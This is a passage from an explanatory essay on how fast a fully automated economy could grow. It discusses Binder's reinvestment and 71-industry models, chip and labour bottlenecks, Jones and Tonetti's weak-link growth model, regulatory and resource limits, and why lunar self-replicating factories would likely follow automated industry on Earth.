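Binder begins with a simple model. Investors build a group of factories that run without people. Each year the old economy diverts a share *f* of its output *Y* to them, and the factories reinvest everything they make, which expands them at a rate *g*. Their capital *K* therefore grows by *gK* + *fY* a year. If they start from nothing, after *t* years they have

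K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose that producing $1 of output a year takes *k* dollars of capital. Total output has doubled once the automated factories produce as much as the old economy, which happens when *K* = *kY*, or after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

The table uses *k* = 3 and *g* = 0.6, so the automated sector alone would double every 1.2 years. Binder treats 13 per cent as roughly the highest possible value of *f*, because that share of American output now goes into buildings, equipment and housing. Most other output would be useless to a robot factory.

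| Share of old economy's output invested | Rise in total output after one year | After three years | Time to first doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6% | 36% | 4.5 years |
| 1% | 0.5% | 3% | 8.7 years |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 12.5 years |

In Binder's own results, output first doubles after about five years if 13 per cent of it is invested in the automated sector, and after about twelve years if 0.1 per cent is. The share invested matters surprisingly little because halving it delays the first doubling by only about one doubling time of the automated sector. Even 0.1 per cent of American output is about $30 billion a year, enough to build many factories.

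### Why electricity is slowest

The fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides where to invest, while consumption stays at its current level. Machinery and metals double within months, since the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the main industries because they are already large, which leaves less spare output to redirect, and because power stations need a lot of capital.

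Every industry uses energy, so Binder takes the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size.

| Growth in utilities' output | Free labour, present hours | Robots and computing paid for, present hours | Robots and computing paid for, plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4.1 years | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Fourfold | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
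| Eightfold | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

In the last column the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its steady rate. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth.

These times assume that new equipment starts producing immediately. With a construction delay of half a year, and half of all output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If the economy reinvests only 30 per cent and construction takes a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Reinvesting more than about 70 per cent barely speeds up growth, because the machinery and construction industries can't expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and machines saves a few months at most, because most of them are already in use and some, such as houses,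 are of little value to heavy industries like steelmaking.

A doubling in four years is still an average growth rate of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than any large economy has sustained. But the four years are counted from the point when machines can already do all the work. In the model, a planner also has perfect foresight, and the first robot factories exist from the start. Binder points out that early construction would probably be slower than in a mature robot economy, though some of the shift towards machinery may have happened before full automation arrives. The model also keeps today's methods of generating power, and the solar economy of the previous section grows more slowly than one that burns fossil fuels.

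### An economy compared with a seed

World industry already makes nearly everything it uses, including its own machine tools, chip factories and power stations. But "you cannot manufacture new workers", as Binder puts it, so extra factories today would have no one to run them. If robots and AI could do the work, existing industry as a whole would become a self-replicating factory, and nobody would have to design a compact version.

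A lunar seed factory has to fit the same range of production into about a hundred tonnes, or rely on Earth for what it lacks.

| | Automated industry on Earth | Lunar seed factory |
|---|---|---|
| Starting equipment | Existing industry; about $34 trillion of productive capital in the United States alone | 100 tonnes in NASA's design |
| What it can't make at first | Workers | Workers, chips and many other parts |
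| Who fills the gaps | Suppliers that expand along with it | Deliveries from Earth |
| If one kind of part runs short | Its price rises and other firms start making it | Copying stops until a delivery arrives |
| What engineers still have to show | That machines can do all the human work | The same, and that a small set of machines can make every part |

The first automated factories on Earth would rely on assisted replication, since they would buy steel, motors and chips from firms that employ people. Those firms can automate too, and their output grows with demand. For a factory on the Moon, importing such supplies becomes unaffordable as the factory grows.

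The difference in cost is also very large. At the delivery prices Jack Clark calculated from SpaceX's list prices, $30 billion a year would pay to land 240 to 300 tonnes on the Moon, not including the cost of the machines.

RepRap's low closure and the lack of a machine that makes its own chips are therefore not arguments against rapid growth on Earth, but both are serious problems for a lunar seed factory. The robots' poor record in repair and unfamiliar tasks matters on both the Earth and the Moon.

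### Chips

A reader commenting on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that the most advanced chips would be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year, because their supply chain is extremely complex and slow to expand, and more money might not speed it up enough. The reader thought a chip shortage might appear only after several doublings, and did not expect it to prevent fairly fast growth.

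Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a growing economy needs, and that chip production could start expanding early to allow for long lead times. He also admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden in one of his larger sectors. This is a weakness, because a sector can have plenty of capacity on average while one indispensable machine is sold out for years. Another reader distinguished the most advanced chips, which need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, from coarser ones that many more plants could make. Robots could use coarser chips for their motors and sensors, but the AI that controls them probably needs advanced ones.

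How much this matters depends on the computing needed to replace a worker. The United States has roughly 160 million workers. At Binder's central figure of 130 workers per server, replacing them would take about 1.2 million servers, with ten million processors, and cost around $520 billion. If each worker took 100 times as much computing, the cost would be $52 trillion, more than the value of all the country's fixed assets. Even if computing later became cheaper, a shortage of that size could delay the start by years.

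The transition model also assumes that a country makes all its additional output at home. Under this assumption, the United States would have to build an advanced chip industry much larger than its present one, including the plants that make chipmaking equipment.

### Tasks that stay with people

Robots may prove unable to do some jobs, but Binder argues that people freed from other work could do them. If one task in 20 still needs a person, the whole workforce can move to those tasks, and production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That is only about 4.3 doublings, so a fast-growing economy would reach the limit fairly soon, though Binder expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If one task in five needed a person, the limit would be fivefold growth, or 2.3 doublings.

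Two Stanford economists reach a much gloomier result. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks that are all necessary, so the weakest link limits the output of the whole. Their elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0 it can't do so at all, and at σ = 1 or above no task is indispensable. They use σ = 0.3. If machines could perform some tasks without limit while the output of all other tasks stayed the same, total output would be multiplied by

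(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is the automated tasks' share of costs. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country less than 1 per cent richer. Unlimited cognitive work, at a third of the economy, would add just under a fifth.

The two calculations look contradictory because they make different assumptions about the freed workers. The formula above leaves the other tasks unchanged, while Binder assumes all the freed workers move into them. In Jones and Tonetti's own production function, moving the workers raises the multiplier to (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)) if all tasks are equally important and people did all of them at first.

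| Elasticity σ | Gain if 95% of tasks need no people and other tasks stay the same | Gain if the freed workers move to the other 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20-fold |
| 0.3 | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | 20-fold | 400-fold |

Binder's twentyfold limit is therefore at the cautious end of the second column of gains. It assumes that a former accountant can learn the remaining work, such as rewiring an old building or freeing a jammed conveyor. If the last tasks need rare skills, the true gain would lie between the two columns for some time.

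Jones and Tonetti also simulate future economic growth, with automation and research each speeding up the other. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, but the model leaves out physical limits on growth, such as the capacity of mines and power stations.

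The slow case is closer to the fast one than it appears from these figures. Growth explodes if a measure of how strongly progress speeds up further progress is above 1. The measure is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. At 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19 per cent a year, but only after a very long time.

The historical measurements behind the model are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far each had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is marked preliminary, and its forecasts have been changing. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a July 2026 critique by Bayesian Investor,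 cites 13 per cent growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30 per cent, expecting automation to come sooner.

The economists and Binder largely agree, though, on the effect of complete automation. In Jones and Tonetti's model, once machines can do every task, output depends on capital alone and growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. They disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each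 side takes such bottlenecks.

Only tasks in mining, manufacturing, energy and construction matter for an industrial explosion, so Binder is right that it doesn't matter whether a robot can replace a babysitter or a lawyer. But evidence from factories suggests that the tasks that are hard to automate include maintenance and handling exceptions, which all four industries need.

### Permits and rival states

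The effect of a wait for permission depends on when it comes. If finished equipment had to stand idle for three years before anyone could use it, the doubling time would rise from 0.88 to about 2.4 years, by the simple formula in the previous section. If firms can apply before they build, a three-year wait delays the first plants by three years but need not slow later growth, because the next applications are already in the queue. A fixed number of approvals would slow growth much more. If an authority allowed only 100 new power stations a year, however many firms applied, growth would be linear instead of exponential, as it is for a lunar factory with a fixed limit on imported parts.

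Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but doubts it can stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. An agreement between the two countries would also have to bind every other country that could import robots.

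This account of the incentives is plausible, but rivalry can also slow growth. A state that fears its neighbour's factories can refuse to sell it chips, machine tools or ore. Each country would then have to build more of the supply chain itself, and lose part of the advantage that an existing economy has over a seed.

### What the Moon and asteroids would add

Oil would be the first resource on Earth to run short. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building a second economy's worth of capital would take 700–1,000 billion of the roughly 1,500 billion barrels that remain. An economy five times the present size would need more than is left. Natural gas would become a serious constraint at eight to ten times the present size. Iron would hardly be a constraint, since even at ten times the present scale, mining each tonne would take only 1.4 times as much capital as it does now.

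The Moon would not relieve the first shortages, because it has no oil or gas and hardly any copper. Metallic asteroids could supply nickel, cobalt and platinum-group metals, but the deep-sea floor also holds a great deal of nickel and cobalt and is much easier to reach.

Space has a stronger advantage in energy and room, but Earth's limits on these would start to favour industry in space only somewhere between ten and a hundred times the present scale. The world now uses about 18 terawatts. At a hundred times that, or between six and seven doublings, fuels and reactors would release about 3.5 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, close to the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels add less heat, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway, but they need land. Panels producing 40 watts per square metre, as Binder's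 plastic film does, would cover 45 million square kilometres at that scale, about 30 per cent of all land, and about 3 per cent at ten times today's energy use.

Sunlight in space has no such competing uses. The Moon alone intercepts about 13,000 terawatts, and free-flying arrays could collect far more. Lunar soil would provide ample aluminium, silicon and iron to build the arrays.

A lunar seed would be far too small to help by then. If it started at 100 tonnes and doubled as often as industry on Earth, it would weigh 10,000 tonnes when Earth's industry had grown a hundredfold. The world's steelworks now make that much in about three minutes. A 100-tonne seed that made its own mass every year would need about 24 doublings, or 24 years, to match those steelworks' annual output.

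A large lunar industry would therefore probably come after an automated industry on Earth. By then, Earth could afford to send thousands of tonnes of cargo instead of one small seed, along with robots already proven in factories on Earth. Transport, scarce elements and the lack of nearby suppliers would still be disadvantages of building on the Moon, but a richer Earth could accept them more easily.

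### SpaceX and Optimus

Some companies speak as if the lunar factory were much closer. In 2026, SpaceX talked of robots building factories on the Moon. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, claims that Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus will be the first von Neumann machine.

These are aims for a robot that Tesla builds in an ordinary factory, with parts from a large supply chain. Binder reports a target price of about $20,000, which depends on mass production on Earth. At Clark's lowest figure of $100,000 per kilogram, landing a 60 kg robot on the Moon would cost $6 million, 300 times the target price.

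Even an excellent humanoid would not be a von Neumann machine by itself. It could do the work of von Neumann's constructor if somebody supplied the parts, as the Cornell cubes did when given four finished modules. To copy itself from lunar soil, it would also need a refinery, a parts plant, a chip factory and a power supply, and it would have to help copy all of them. The claim makes more sense if it refers to a whole industry in which Optimus robots do the work, but it is then hard to say what else the first ship would have to carry.

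Outsiders could judge a plan that gave the mass of that first delivery, the parts Earth would keep supplying, a date and a budget. The NASA team in 1980 at least estimated the mass of its seed, and Metzger and colleagues set out what would still come from Earth in each generation. A much more modest but useful early milestone would be for Optimus robots to attempt Phase A of the NASA team's plan, which ends when a copy has made a copy of its own.
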